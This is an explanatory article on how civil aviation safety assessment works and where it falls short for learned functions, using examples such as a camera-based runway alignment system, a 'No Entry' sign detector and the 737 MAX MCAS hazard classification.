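# Safety analysis of autonomous aircraft and its limits for learned functions

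## How aircraft safety is assessed and what changes when a function is learned

Safety analysis in civil aviation examines how an aircraft's systems can fail, how bad each failure would be and how often it may happen. A manufacturer must complete it before a regulator, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), will approve a new type of aircraft. The methods were developed for machinery, electronics and hand-written software. Engineers now also propose learned functions, whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a neural network that finds the runway in a camera image or one that reads the signs beside a taxiway. Some of these would serve aircraft that fly with little or no help from a pilot. Whether the existing analysis still works for learned functions depends on the assumptions behind each of its steps.

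The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for large aeroplanes, distinguishes between failures, errors and failure conditions. A *failure* is an occurrence after which a part no longer works as intended, whether it stops or misbehaves. An *error* is a mistake by a person, including a designer's mistake in a requirement or a line of code. Errors can cause failures, but the FAA does not count them as failures. A *failure condition* is the resulting state of the aircraft and the people in or near it, given the phase of flight and the surrounding conditions.

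### Listing what can go wrong

The industry usually follows two guidelines from the standards body SAE: ARP4754B, on developing aircraft and their systems, and *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023). Neither is compulsory, but the FAA accepts the methods in both.

The work starts with a functional hazard assessment (FHA). Engineers list the functions of the aircraft and each of its systems, such as slowing the aircraft on the runway or warning of a fire in the hold. They work out what would happen if each function stopped, worked wrongly or started unintentionally, and assign each resulting failure condition one of five severities. At the level of the whole aircraft, the assessment does not depend on how a function will be built, so a learned function can go through an FHA like any other. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024)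 applies an FHA to a network that uses electrical measurements to identify the type of device connected to an aircraft computer. Confusing two colours of LED has no effect on safety. If the network mistakes another device for an LED and the computer drives it as one, the result could be a fire, which the paper classes as catastrophic.

| Severity | Typical effects | Large aeroplanes | Smallest class of aeroplane |
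|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit, level E | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³, level D | 10⁻³, level D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵, level C | 10⁻⁴, level C |
| Hazardous | Crew no longer reliable, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷, level B | 10⁻⁵, level C |
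| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹, level A | 10⁻⁶, level C |

The powers of ten are quantitative safety objectives, which set the highest acceptable average probability of each failure condition per flight hour over the whole fleet's life. The letters are development assurance levels (DALs), which set how rigorously engineers must develop a function or a part of it. The figures for the smallest aeroplanes come from the FAA's *AC 23.1309-1E* (2011), which divides small aeroplanes into four classes. Its top class, commuter aircraft, has the same limits as large aeroplanes, and the letters A to D in the third column are the FAA's levels for primary systems in that class. EASA uses the same severities and probability terms for large aeroplanes. For small ones, EASA's *AMC & GM to CS-23* (2025) lists the industry standard ASTM F3230 as the practice for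 safety assessment.

The limit of 10⁻⁹ dates from Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators assumed that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which set a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. They then assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit equally among them, which gave 10⁻⁹ for each. The FAA later did the same calculation for the smallest aeroplanes. It assumed one fatal accident per 10,000 hours in poor visibility, with a tenth of such accidents due to systems, and ten catastrophic conditions, which gives a limit of 10⁻⁶ for each.

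The limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours rests on a couple of round estimates. That rate is far too low to verify by testing, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. An applicant has to calculate it from the failure rates of parts that fail often enough to observe. The FAA knows such calculations are weak, so it also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is.

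### Failure rates for hardware, rigour for software

Physical parts wear out, overheat and crack, and manufacturers can count how often this happens. Software does not degrade in these ways, but a flaw in a program is present from the start and causes a failure whenever the conditions that trigger it occur.

Engineers used to catch design mistakes by testing a system exhaustively. For complex systems, the FAA says this may be impossible, because nobody can determine all the system's states, or impractical, because there are too many tests to run. Developers instead use development assurance, which is planned, systematic work on requirements, design and implementation that gives adequate confidence that they have found and corrected the errors. The worse the possible effect of an error, the more of this work they must do. The accepted guidelines are DO-178C for software and DO-254 for complex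 electronic hardware.

Software is therefore assigned an assurance level, such as level A, rather than a failure rate. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, points out that the guidelines deliberately avoid failure probability for software, and that only the severity of the failure condition connects the assurance level to a target failure probability. Level A describes how thoroughly people looked for mistakes in a program and does not mean that the program has a failure probability of 10⁻⁹.

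### From the preliminary assessment to the final one

The preliminary system safety assessment (PSSA) checks a proposed design against the objectives set by the FHA, while the design is still easy to change. Its main tool is the fault tree, a diagram that traces one failure condition at the top down to the events that could produce it. An OR gate means that any one of the events below it is enough to cause the event above, so the probabilities roughly add when the events are rare. An AND gate means that all the events below it must happen, so the probabilities multiply if the events are independent.

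The FAA gives an example of a fault tree for a catastrophic failure condition, in which one branch requires two parts to fail. The first part fails at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, so its probability of failing during a 2.5-hour flight is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. The second fails at a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, but its failure can go undetected for up to 1,000 hours, so the probability that it has failed can reach 4 × 10⁻³. The probability that both have failed is then 10⁻⁹ for the flight, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. This is within the limit, but the FAA still rejects the combination because the probability of the hidden failure may not exceed 10⁻³.

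The system safety assessment (SSA) checks the finished system. Engineers rely on failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which they list each way each part can fail and trace the effects upwards, the opposite direction from a fault tree. The results supply the events and rates at the bottom of the tree. A complete part-by-part analysis is not feasible for modern microcircuits, so engineers analyse functional blocks and compensate with pessimistic assumptions, such as that every failure of a block leads to the dangerous condition under study. A final assessment combines the SSAs of all the systems to check the aircraft as a whole.

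Multiplying failure probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. They are not independent when they share a common cause, a single event or flaw that defeats several elements at once. Suppose that each of two channels has a 10⁻⁵ probability of failing in a one-hour flight. If they fail independently, the probability of losing both is 10⁻¹⁰. If one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables both channels, the probability is about 10⁻⁷, a thousand times higher.

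Engineers use three analyses to look for causes that could make several parts of an aircraft fail together. Zonal analysis covers equipment that sits close together, where a leak or a chafed cable can spread damage. Particular risk analysis covers outside events such as bird strikes, burst tyres and lightning. Common mode analysis covers mistakes in specification, design or maintenance that several channels share. The FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent.

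### A windshear warning from start to finish

Windshear, a sudden change of wind over a short distance, is dangerous near the ground. A predictive windshear system uses radar to look for it ahead of the aircraft and warns the crew. The FAA mentions this system as one with complex software but simple malfunctions: false alerts, misleading information, and loss of the ability to predict windshear. The severities and rates that follow are invented for illustration.

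In the functional hazard assessment (FHA), the engineers classify a loss of the function as minor if the crew know about it, since they can plan around it. A silent loss is major, with a limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour and development assurance level C. In the preliminary system safety assessment (PSSA), they expect the radar to fail at 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour and the processor at 2 × 10⁻⁵. Either failure ends the function, so the total is 7 × 10⁻⁵, seven times the limit for a silent loss. They add a monitor that reports nine out of ten failures, which reduces the rate of silent loss to 7 × 10⁻⁶. A common cause analysis then finds that the processor and monitor share a power supply. Its failure, at 10⁻⁶ per hour, would also be silent, which raises the rate of silent loss to 8 × 10⁻⁶, still within the limit.

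When the real radar arrives, its supplier's FMEA gives a failure rate of 8 × 10⁻⁵ per hour instead of 5 × 10⁻⁵, which raises the SSA total to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. The design barely passes, because the FAA treats its limits as orders of magnitude and tolerates a factor of two at this severity.

The calculation does not include the program that turns radar echoes into warnings. Its developers work to level C, with requirements, reviews and tests. If they still leave a bug that makes the system miss one kind of storm, the calculated total remains 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

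### What a trained network is

A neural network is a mathematical formula with a great many adjustable numbers in it. Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components in Aerospace*, a NASA report, describe the standard form as layers of nodes, with links from each layer to the next. In the simplest case a layer takes a list of numbers *x*, such as the brightness of each pixel, and computes

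*y* = σ(*Wx* + *b*)

where *W* holds the weights on the links, *b* holds an offset for each node, and σ is a fixed function that bends the result so that the layers together can represent more than a straight line. The output *y* becomes the next layer's input. Training sets *W* and *b*. No engineer chooses an individual weight, and an individual weight seldom has a meaning that an engineer could check.

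In supervised learning, the developers have examples labeled with the right answers, such as pictures of taxiways with every sign marked. They divide these examples into training, validation and test sets. An algorithm adjusts the network's weights on the training data until its answers come close to the right ones. The developers use the validation data to tune the result and hold back the test data to measure how well the finished network performs on new examples. Learning is *offline* when the algorithm processes the whole training set at once. A model is *static*, or frozen, when its weights no longer change after training.

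In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a score, and training shifts its behaviour towards whatever scores well. The developers have to express what they want through the score, and they have no list of correct actions to check the results against. EASA (2026) addressed reinforcement learning in the proposed third issue of its Concept Paper on artificial intelligence, which it released in June 2026 for comment until August.

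A third possibility is learning in service, where the weights go on changing in flight. The trouble for a regulator is plain enough: the function in the air is no longer the one it approved. Agogino and colleagues leave this case aside and describe a tamer alternative, in which the operator gathers data in service, the developer trains a new static model on the ground, and the new model replaces the old. (They use "online learning" for something else, namely training that takes its examples one after another. A developer can do that before the aircraft ever flies.)

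Most of the work on aircraft concerns frozen, supervised networks. A frozen network is deterministic, though people often think it is erratic. Pai distinguishes the function *f* that the network computes from *g*, the true relation between inputs and right answers, which nobody usually knows in full. Because *f* is fixed, the same input always gives the same output, whether or not *f*(*x*) equals *g*(*x*). The images an aircraft encounters vary, but if the network overlooks a sign in one particular image, it will overlook it in that image every time, on every aircraft in the fleet, even when the hardware is working perfectly.

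### Autonomy without learning, learning without autonomy

Automation and machine learning are different things, though discussions of "AI in aircraft" tend to conflate them. An ordinary autopilot holds height and heading without a pilot's hand on the controls, but it contains nothing learned. Pai describes the reverse case, a learned network that looks for "No Entry" signs at an airport and alerts the pilots when it finds one. The pilots are already looking for the signs themselves, so the network is only an extra layer of protection. Loss of the alert therefore counts as minor, with a limit of 10⁻³ per hour.

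EASA grades AI systems by what the human still has to do, and lists four levels in a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators (EASA, 2026).

| Level | What the system does | The human's part |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision | No direct interaction |
| 1 | Helps a person to gather information, analyse it or decide | Decides |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically, in cooperation with a person | Oversees |
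| 3 | Carries out operations automatically | Little or no intervention in real time |

The ranking does not depend on whether a function is learned. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a hypothetical design in which networks read camera images after touchdown and the autopilot uses the result to steer the aircraft to the centre line of the runway. The design is at Level 2 if a pilot can override the autopilot, and at Level 3B if the autopilot has approval to land with no human involved.

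Autonomy complicates safety analysis even when none of the software is learned, because it removes the pilots. The FAA lets engineers take credit for the crew's response to a failure. If a warning is recognisable and the response does not overload anyone, the analysis may assume that the crew responds correctly, and the FAA considers it infeasible to assign a probability to pilots' mistakes. The analysis therefore treats a competent crew as close to a perfect component. Without a crew, engineers can no longer take that credit. A failure that was minor because somebody would notice it may become hazardous or worse, and the system that replaces the pilot needs its own severity, objective and DAL.

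### What the process takes for granted

An FHA depends on people being able to list the failures. This works well for the windshear system, where three malfunctions cover whatever the software may do. The list of top-level failures is just as short for a learned function such as a sign detector, which can miss a sign or report one that is not there. The causes of these failures are harder to list. Luettig and colleagues attribute wrong detections to faults or changes in the connected device and to software errors, but neither category obviously covers a network that runs exactly as built and still misreads a healthy device. Conventional systems can also do harm when nothing has failed, so some analysts use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which starts from unsafe commands instead of broken parts.

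Fault trees assume that hardware fails at random, at some rate per hour, and that the failures of separate parts are largely independent. This is a fair approximation for solder joints and pumps. A frozen neural network's mistakes, however, depend on its inputs. Two copies running on separate computers with the same view of a runway in low sun will make the same mistake at the same moment, which counts as one failure under the FAA's definition.

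Development assurance assumes that code can be traced to requirements. Developers state what the system must do and break this down into smaller requirements, which a reviewer can trace to pieces of code and back. In a neural network, requirements can be traced only as far as the weights. EASA warns that a learned system's behaviour may be hard to describe fully through such requirements, and Luettig et al. and Paul et al. doubt that current standards are sufficient for learned systems.

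Finally, the process assumes that the operating conditions are known. The FAA expects equipment to work throughout the envelope in the flight manual and in the turbulence, lightning, rain and radio interference that an aircraft can reasonably be expected to meet, up to severities set by standards and precedent. For some conditions it also publishes accepted probabilities. For a network that reads camera images, the conditions that matter may include the height of the sun, rubber marks over the runway paint and dirt on the lens, and the engineers have to establish for themselves how often each occurs. They need these frequencies because the network gives wrong answers on a fixed set of inputs, so its failure rate depends on how often those inputs occur in operation.

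## Failure conditions: when a learned function is wrong without being broken

Veering off the runway is equally dangerous whether a camera failed, a cable broke or a neural network misread the runway markings. But a list of things that can break may omit the network's error, because the network can misread the markings without being broken.

The definitions of a failure condition leave some doubt about whether a learned function's wrong output counts as one. The FAA's current definition covers conditions to which failures *or errors* contribute. Paul and colleagues use an older wording, which mentions only failures, in their July 2026 assessment of a runway alignment system. A frozen network that misreads a clear image has not failed in the usual sense, because it would have misread the same image on the day its developers finished it.

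### Lost, wrong, or not good enough

In a functional hazard assessment (FHA), engineers consider two ways for each function to fail: a *loss of function*, in which the output stops, and a *malfunction*, in which the output continues but is wrong. A malfunction is *undetected* if neither the crew nor any monitor notices it. An undetected malfunction is often worse than a loss. For example, a pilot will look at the standby instrument if the altimeter goes blank, but may fly into a hill if it reads 500 feet too high.

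A *performance insufficiency* occurs when every part works as built but the output is still wrong. The car industry addresses this in ISO 21448, separately from malfunctions, which ISO 26262 covers. The software company itemis gives the example of a camera that fails to detect an obstacle in low sun. The camera meets its specification, but either the specification or the camera's physical performance is not good enough for that situation.

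The FAA's definitions include no equivalent term. A network's weakness in low sun would fall under the current definition of a failure condition if it counted as a development error. But developers may carry out every planned step correctly and still produce a network that gives a wrong answer for one image in a thousand. Paul and colleagues regard such wrong answers as acceptable behaviour for an AI model, since no model is right every time.

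*Machine learning failure modes and failure rates* (Pai, 2023), a message to a system safety mailing list, described a dispute over whether a learned model has failure modes at all. The dispute was in the joint committee of SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, that was drafting guidance on machine learning in aircraft. Engineers had disagreed in much the same way about conventional software. EASA's draft guidance at the time accepted failure modes for learned models, which Pai thought contradicted EASA's own position that software has none.

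In a hazard assessment, including a wrong output matters more than what it is called. The FAA already expects an FHA to consider "normal system responses to unusual and abnormal external factors", which is broad enough to include a fault-free network's response to low sun. Engineers who look only at parts with a high safety rating could still miss this hazard. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) uses case studies from road vehicles to argue that weak perception can lead to dangerous behaviour even in components with no safety rating.

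### A hypothetical system for staying on the runway

The system that Paul and colleagues assess would keep an aircraft on the centre line after touchdown, for instance if the pilots had passed out. It has three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing. Each camera feeds its own runway perception subsystem, made up of an input filter and a neural network. The filter is meant to block images unlike those in the training data. For each image that passes, the network estimates *d*, the aircraft's sideways distance from the centre line, and *θ*, the angle between the aircraft's nose and the centre line. The flight management system combines the three networks' estimates and sends steering commands to the autopilot.

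The FHA covers the landing phase and lists failure conditions at three levels.

| Level | Failure condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | Loss of lateral steering | The aircraft cannot land safely |
| Whole system | Incorrect lateral steering | The aircraft cannot land safely |
| Perception subsystems | Loss of correction data from all three | The flight management system may be unable to find the path |
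| Perception subsystems | Hazardously misleading correction data from the combined set | The flight management system may choose a wrong path |
| Network | Robustness failure: noise, tilt or stretching that the training data did not include | The network gives wrong values |
| Network | Out-of-distribution input, for example after a change of sensor or calibration | The filter blocks the image and the network gives no output |

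Paul and colleagues class all six failure conditions as catastrophic, which calls for development assurance level (DAL) A. A failure at one level can cause a failure at another. A robustness failure produces wrong values of *d* and *θ*, which can cause the flight management system to steer the aircraft off the runway. A network produces no values when its image is blocked, and if this happens to all three networks, the aircraft loses its steering.

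The out-of-distribution entry holds only if the filter works. If the filter lets an out-of-distribution image through, the network still outputs two numbers, and the result is a malfunction instead of a loss. Paul and colleagues leave open how to define such images precisely enough to build the filter.

In many systems, detecting a malfunction makes it less severe because the crew can switch the function off and manage without it. Detection helps less here because losing the steering is also catastrophic. The design requires the flight management system to announce a failure when all three networks disagree for ten cycles in a row, but this check would not catch a mistake that the networks shared. The announcement stops the aircraft from using bad steering data, but it is only useful if a pilot or another system can then take over.

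### What the networks got wrong

Paul and colleagues used a public dataset from Stanford and networks that other researchers had already trained on it. The images come from a flight simulator, X-Plane 11, in which a Cessna 208B moves along one runway at Grant County International Airport in the morning, in the afternoon, under overcast skies and at night. A simulated camera on the right wing took one image per second, so the 179,327 training images amount to about 50 hours. Another 26,396 images are for testing. The design also has cameras on the nose and left wing, but the dataset includes no images from those positions.

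The developers wanted a network simple enough to analyse with Marabou, a tool for proving properties of neural networks, so they shrank the images. They cropped out the sky and the aircraft's nose, reduced the rest to 128 by 256 grey pixels and divided this into 128 squares. For each square, they kept only the average of its 16 brightest pixels.

They trained one network for each kind of lighting and a fifth, called ALL, on all the images. Paul and colleagues use the ALL network for their system. The table shows each network's loss on the test images. The loss combines the squared errors in *d* and *θ*, so lower is better.

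| Trained on | Morning test | Afternoon test | Overcast test | Night test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Overcast | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| ALL | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

Night images are clearly out of distribution for the networks trained only in daylight, and those networks perform very poorly on them. But the network trained only on night images also has a loss of 21.6 at night, while each daytime network has a loss between 1.2 and 3.3 in its own lighting. The ALL network does better at night than the night-only network, but its loss there is still four to six times its loss by day.

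These losses cannot be converted directly into metres because they combine errors in distance and angle. If the loss is a plain sum of squared errors in metres and degrees, the ALL network's typical sideways error is at most √15.7, or about 4 metres, at night and a little under 2 metres by day. These limits attribute all of the loss to distance, although some of it must come from the angle.

The network is less accurate at night, even on the kind of image it was trained for, and neither of the two network-level failure conditions explains the 15.7. The test images had no added noise or distortion, so it is not a robustness failure. Nor are the images out of distribution, because they show the same simulated runway from the same camera, and the training set contained 45,118 night images, slightly more than for any other lighting. A perfect filter would therefore let them through. Shrinking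 the images so heavily may be part of the reason for the lower accuracy, although Paul and colleagues do not test this.

They do recognise this kind of error elsewhere in the same work, where they count a wrong output for an ordinary but previously unseen image as a failure condition. They also define network-level failure conditions to include any behaviour that can lead to a failure condition at a higher level. Their table omits plain error even though this definition covers it. They call the list non-exhaustive and put the search for further conditions outside the scope of the project.

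The omission still matters, because engineers derive requirements from the list. The only requirement meant to address a network-level condition is that the training data must include all known variations of the input, such as distortions. This does not help with the night images, which were already in the training data. Another requirement is that the network must compute the angle to the centre line, but it gives no tolerance and does not mention the sideways distance. A network that was off by 4 metres at night could meet both requirements. They are only illustrations, but a real project would need to set a maximum acceptable error before anyone could say whether the network had met its requirements.

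### What would make the list complete

Once someone has set a time limit and a tolerance, the list of possible outcomes for the system's outputs is logically complete. Either *d* and *θ* do not arrive in time, or they arrive in time and are within tolerance, or they arrive in time but are outside it.

The tolerance has to limit how long an error lasts as well as how large it is. One wrong estimate will probably do no harm if the next is right, because the aircraft has barely moved. But successive images of a runway look much alike, so a frozen network that makes an error on one is likely to make a similar error on the next few. An average loss does not distinguish isolated errors from persistent ones. A network that is 4 metres out on every image has a mean squared error of 16, and so does one that is 40 metres out on one image in a hundred and exactly right on the rest. Pai writes more generally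 that the relationship between a system's safety objectives and the measures used to judge a model is often unclear.

The causes of a wrong output can also be divided up so that nothing falls outside. For a frozen network, four cases are enough:

- The computer does not carry out the network as trained, because of a hardware fault or a bug.
- The computer works, but the image comes from outside the intended conditions.
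- The image comes from within those conditions, but some disturbance of it changes the answer.
- The image is ordinary and undisturbed, and the network is wrong anyway.

Conventional analysis deals with hardware faults and bugs, and the table by Paul and colleagues has entries for unfamiliar and disturbed images. Adding an entry for ordinary images that the network gets wrong would formally complete the list, but an engineer could not design against so general an entry. To be useful, it must be broken down into particular circumstances, such as night, a wet surface or worn paint, and that breakdown has no logical end point. Paul and colleagues concede that it is hard to prove that all the failure conditions of such a system have been found. Even with conventional systems, the FAA relies on experienced engineering judgment for completeness.

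The developers found the night weakness because they had sorted their test images by lighting. A single average for the ALL network over all 26,396 images would have been about 6.4, which would not have shown that one condition was much worse than the rest. Other weaknesses may remain hidden because nobody sorted the images by the relevant property, or because the one simulated runway did not have it.

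### Severity and the supervising pilot

An FHA must also rate the severity of each failure condition. Paul and colleagues class a failure of the runway system as catastrophic whether or not a human is there to override the autopilot. This classification partly reflects their decision to assume level A from the start so that they could try out their safety arguments on a demanding case.

Under existing policy, the severity of a runway excursion depends on the aircraft's speed. According to *Runway Excursion Hazard Classification*, a paper from CATA, a group of certification authorities, the FAA treats an uncontrolled excursion as catastrophic at "high taxi speeds" or above and as hazardous below that. Applicants may argue for a different classification, and EASA uses a scale based on the speed at which the aircraft leaves the runway. The landing phase in the runway system's FHA lasts until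 the aircraft leaves the runway or stops, so classifying the failure condition as catastrophic for the whole phase is cautious, because the phase includes speeds at which the condition might only be hazardous.

For many other functions, the severity depends on what the pilot can do. Missing a "No Entry" sign, for example, is minor when two pilots are also looking. If there are no pilots and no other system detects signs, the same miss could send an aircraft onto a runway in use. An analyst who classed that as hazardous would have to tighten the limit from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁷ per hour, even though the network makes the same mistakes as before.

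The FAA allows this credit for human intervention only if the applicant checks that the system gives the crew an indication, that they will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act correctly in time. The analysis should also consider what happens if they act late or not at all. Crew action may reduce the severity of a failure condition, but the applicant must not use it as a substitute for sound design.

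### The 737 MAX: a listed hazard with the wrong severity

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how much can depend on this credit, even in a system with no learned function. Its new engines tended to pitch the nose up at a high angle of attack, when the wing was already at a steep angle to the oncoming air. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser at the tail. MCAS acted in manual flight with the flaps up, when either of two sensors indicated a high angle of attack. If the pilots countered it with their trim switches and the reading stayed high, it acted again five seconds later.

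Boeing's FHA included the possibility that MCAS would act when it should not. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined the assessment after two fatal crashes. Its report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), explains that Boeing had classed the hazard as major because it assumed pilots would quickly recognise the unwanted movement, counter it with the normal controls and follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser. FAA guidance allowed such assumptions.

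Boeing had pilots assess the hazard in a simulator, but the tests moved the stabiliser directly and did not simulate any cause. In service, a faulty sensor could trigger MCAS together with several warnings that the tests left out. The control column shook to warn of a stall, and alerts reported that airspeed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit.

On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, one sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the other. The automatic system pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the pilots countered it each time until the last few. All 189 people on board died. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, the two sensors differed by about 59 degrees. The flight data suggest that the crew used the electric trim cutoff switches, but the aircraft was still badly out of trim, and the switches later appear to have been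 turned back on. All 157 people on board died. On the flight before the first crash, a different Lion Air crew had met the same fault. They cut off the electric trim, found that the problem returned when they restored it, cut it off again and landed safely.

The NTSB found that the three crews had responded in different ways, none of which matched Boeing's assumptions. It concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect the pilots. These findings were preliminary, and the NTSB stressed that it had not analysed the pilots' actions. A catastrophic rating would also have ruled out a design in which one bad sensor could set off the whole sequence, because of the rule against single failures.

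MCAS acted on a wrong sensor reading, so it was not a performance insufficiency in the sense used above. The FHA listed the right hazard but rated its severity too low. The 737 crews had too many alerts, whereas a pilot supervising the runway system might get none. If the networks are 4 metres out at night but roughly agree with each other, nothing has broken that would trigger an alert. The pilot would have to notice the drift by looking at a dark runway, and would have only a few seconds to correct it.

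The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that might accompany a failure, and that the FAA develop better methods for checking assumptions about pilots. As Congress instructed, the FAA's 2024 guidance emphasises clear documentation of failure modes and of how long pilots take to respond to them, but it still allows credit for a correct pilot response.

### Extending the assessment into operations

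In *Towards Computational Functional Hazard Assessment (CFHA)*, Mbaye, Hulse and colleagues at NASA propose a broader kind of FHA for aircraft with more autonomy. They accept that the current process is adequate for conventional aircraft, but it leaves a good deal to the pilot. If a pilot handles severe weather badly, this is usually seen as human error and a matter for pilot qualification. If the aircraft is supposed to handle the weather itself, the same event becomes a design hazard, and the FHA has to include it even though no part has failed.

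Severity is also harder to assign. Losing an unmanned aircraft over a city may be much worse than losing it over open country. An aircraft that fights wildfires might do surveillance on one mission and carry supplies on another, so even its list of functions can change. Mbaye and colleagues also point out that different experts often derive different functions for the same system.

The proposal has three steps. Analysts first collect hazards from incident reports and operational data, using software to search the text and their own judgment to decide what is relevant. They then describe the aircraft's functions in a formal modelling language, including how these interact with operators and the environment. Finally, they simulate many scenarios, with single faults, combinations of faults and changes in conditions such as the weather. After the aircraft enters service, they update the model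 with new operational data and run the simulations again.

This would address gaps in both of the cases above. A simulation that passed a false sensor reading through a model of the whole 737 cockpit could have shown Boeing that the alerts would all arrive together, but Boeing would still have needed tests with pilots to learn how they would respond. For the runway system, a simulation that varied the lighting could reveal the weakness at night, but only if it ran the actual network instead of assuming correct values of *d* and *θ*.

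So far this is a concept, and Mbaye and colleagues do not show that it finds hazards that experts miss. They say their earlier attempts were not integrated well enough to carry new data through to the models. They also warn that simulations take a lot of work to set up and validate and still reflect the analyst's assumptions, and that incident data may be incomplete, especially where reporting is voluntary. For a new kind of aircraft there may be hardly any data, and analysts would have to use records from piloted flights. Those records would be of limited use for the runway networks, because the record of a pilot's safe night landing does not show what a network would have output for the same view.

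## Failure probability: placing a learned function in a fault tree

A fault tree needs a probability for each event at its lowest level. Engineers use failure rates for hardware and leave conventional software out of the tree, but neither practice suits a network that misreads ordinary images. Its mistakes do not come from broken parts, so hardware failure rates do not cover them, and they are common enough that a tree without them could miss the largest contribution to the failure condition.

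### Whether a deterministic network can have a failure probability

Pai argues that it can, in four steps:

1. A frozen network computes a fixed function, so its answer to any particular input *x* is either always right or always wrong.
2. In service, inputs occur with certain long-run frequencies, Pr(*x*).
3. Wrong answers therefore have a long-run frequency too, which is the total frequency of the inputs that produce them: P(wrong) = Σ **1**(*x*) Pr(*x*), where **1**(*x*) is 1 if the network gets *x* wrong and 0 if it gets it right.
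4. If a wrong answer counts as a failure, this sum is a probability of failure.

All the randomness comes from the second step. Suppose a detector misses "No Entry" signs whenever the sun is low behind them, and never otherwise. If 2% of encounters with these signs happen in that light, the probability of a miss is 0.02, even though anyone who knew the light in advance could predict every result.

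Machine learning researchers call this sum the generalisation error, meaning the expected error on new inputs from the conditions of use, with each wrong answer scored as 1 and each right answer as 0. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) equates it with the "probability of failure on demand" in IEC 61508, a general safety standard for electronic systems.

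This argument was made for hand-written software before it was applied to neural networks. In 1993 Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, accepted that a program is either correct or incorrect, but pointed out that its errors appear at random because it receives random inputs from its surroundings. The same reasoning would justify a failure probability for bugs in the windshear program, yet Pai's fault tree follows recommended practice in leaving out conventional software errors and departs from it only for the network.

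That asymmetry can be defended on practical grounds. Developers correct a bug when they find it, and the bugs that remain are usually too rare to measure. A network, by contrast, goes into service with an error rate that its developers have measured and accepted. The objection in DO-178C, the software guideline, is also practical. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) points out that DO-178C offers no guidance on predicting software reliability because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

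Daniels and Tudor object to the idea that a program has the same chance of success every time it runs. One of their examples is a program that works correctly for 65,535 runs and fails on the next because a counter overflows. Another is a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without an error and then fails.

The leap-year example applies to the sign detector's network. A detector tested from April to September could have a perfect record and then start missing signs in December, when the sun is low even at midday. The example of the counter does not apply, because the network keeps no memory from one image to the next.

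A failure probability therefore depends on both the network and its environment. Littlewood and Strigini made this point about all software in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), and added that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another. If the detector in the example moves to an airport where 10% of encounters happen in low sun, its failure probability rises from 0.02 to 0.1 without any change to its weights.

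Hardware failure rates also depend on conditions, but engineers usually know which stresses matter, such as heat and vibration, and can assume that more stress means more failures. Software fails on particular combinations of circumstances, so it has no comparable scale of stress. A fault tree can include a failure probability for a network if it states the conditions of use, but engineers may not know how often those conditions occur.

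### A budget for missed signs

Pai's "No Entry" sign detector is part of an emergency braking system that Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues had already assessed in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (2024). Its network processes images from a forward-facing camera, and a simple rule confirms a sign if at least 6 of 12 consecutive results are detections. A controller then alerts the crew. The system can also apply the brakes, but the example covers only the alert.

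The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, or 15.4 metres per second, and the detection distance is at most 85 metres. If the pilot takes 3 seconds to react, the aircraft travels 46 metres before braking, and braking at 6 metres per second squared takes another 20. This leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for the 12 images. The network therefore receives about ten images a second, and the aircraft moves only about 1.5 metres between them.

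Pai corrects the fault tree in the original case study, in which Dmitriev and colleagues treated a missing alert as a loss of the alerting function. A missing alert is instead a malfunction, because it can occur while every part of the system is available and working. The revised tree divides malfunctions into false alerts and missing alerts. One possible cause of a missing alert is that the network failed to detect the sign in too many images.

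The original case study allotted 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to the network missing a sign, out of the limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour for a minor failure condition. An average flight encounters two such signs, so Pai halves the figure to 2 × 10⁻⁴. The stated unit is a taxi operation, but dividing by the number of signs effectively makes the figure a limit for each encounter with a sign.

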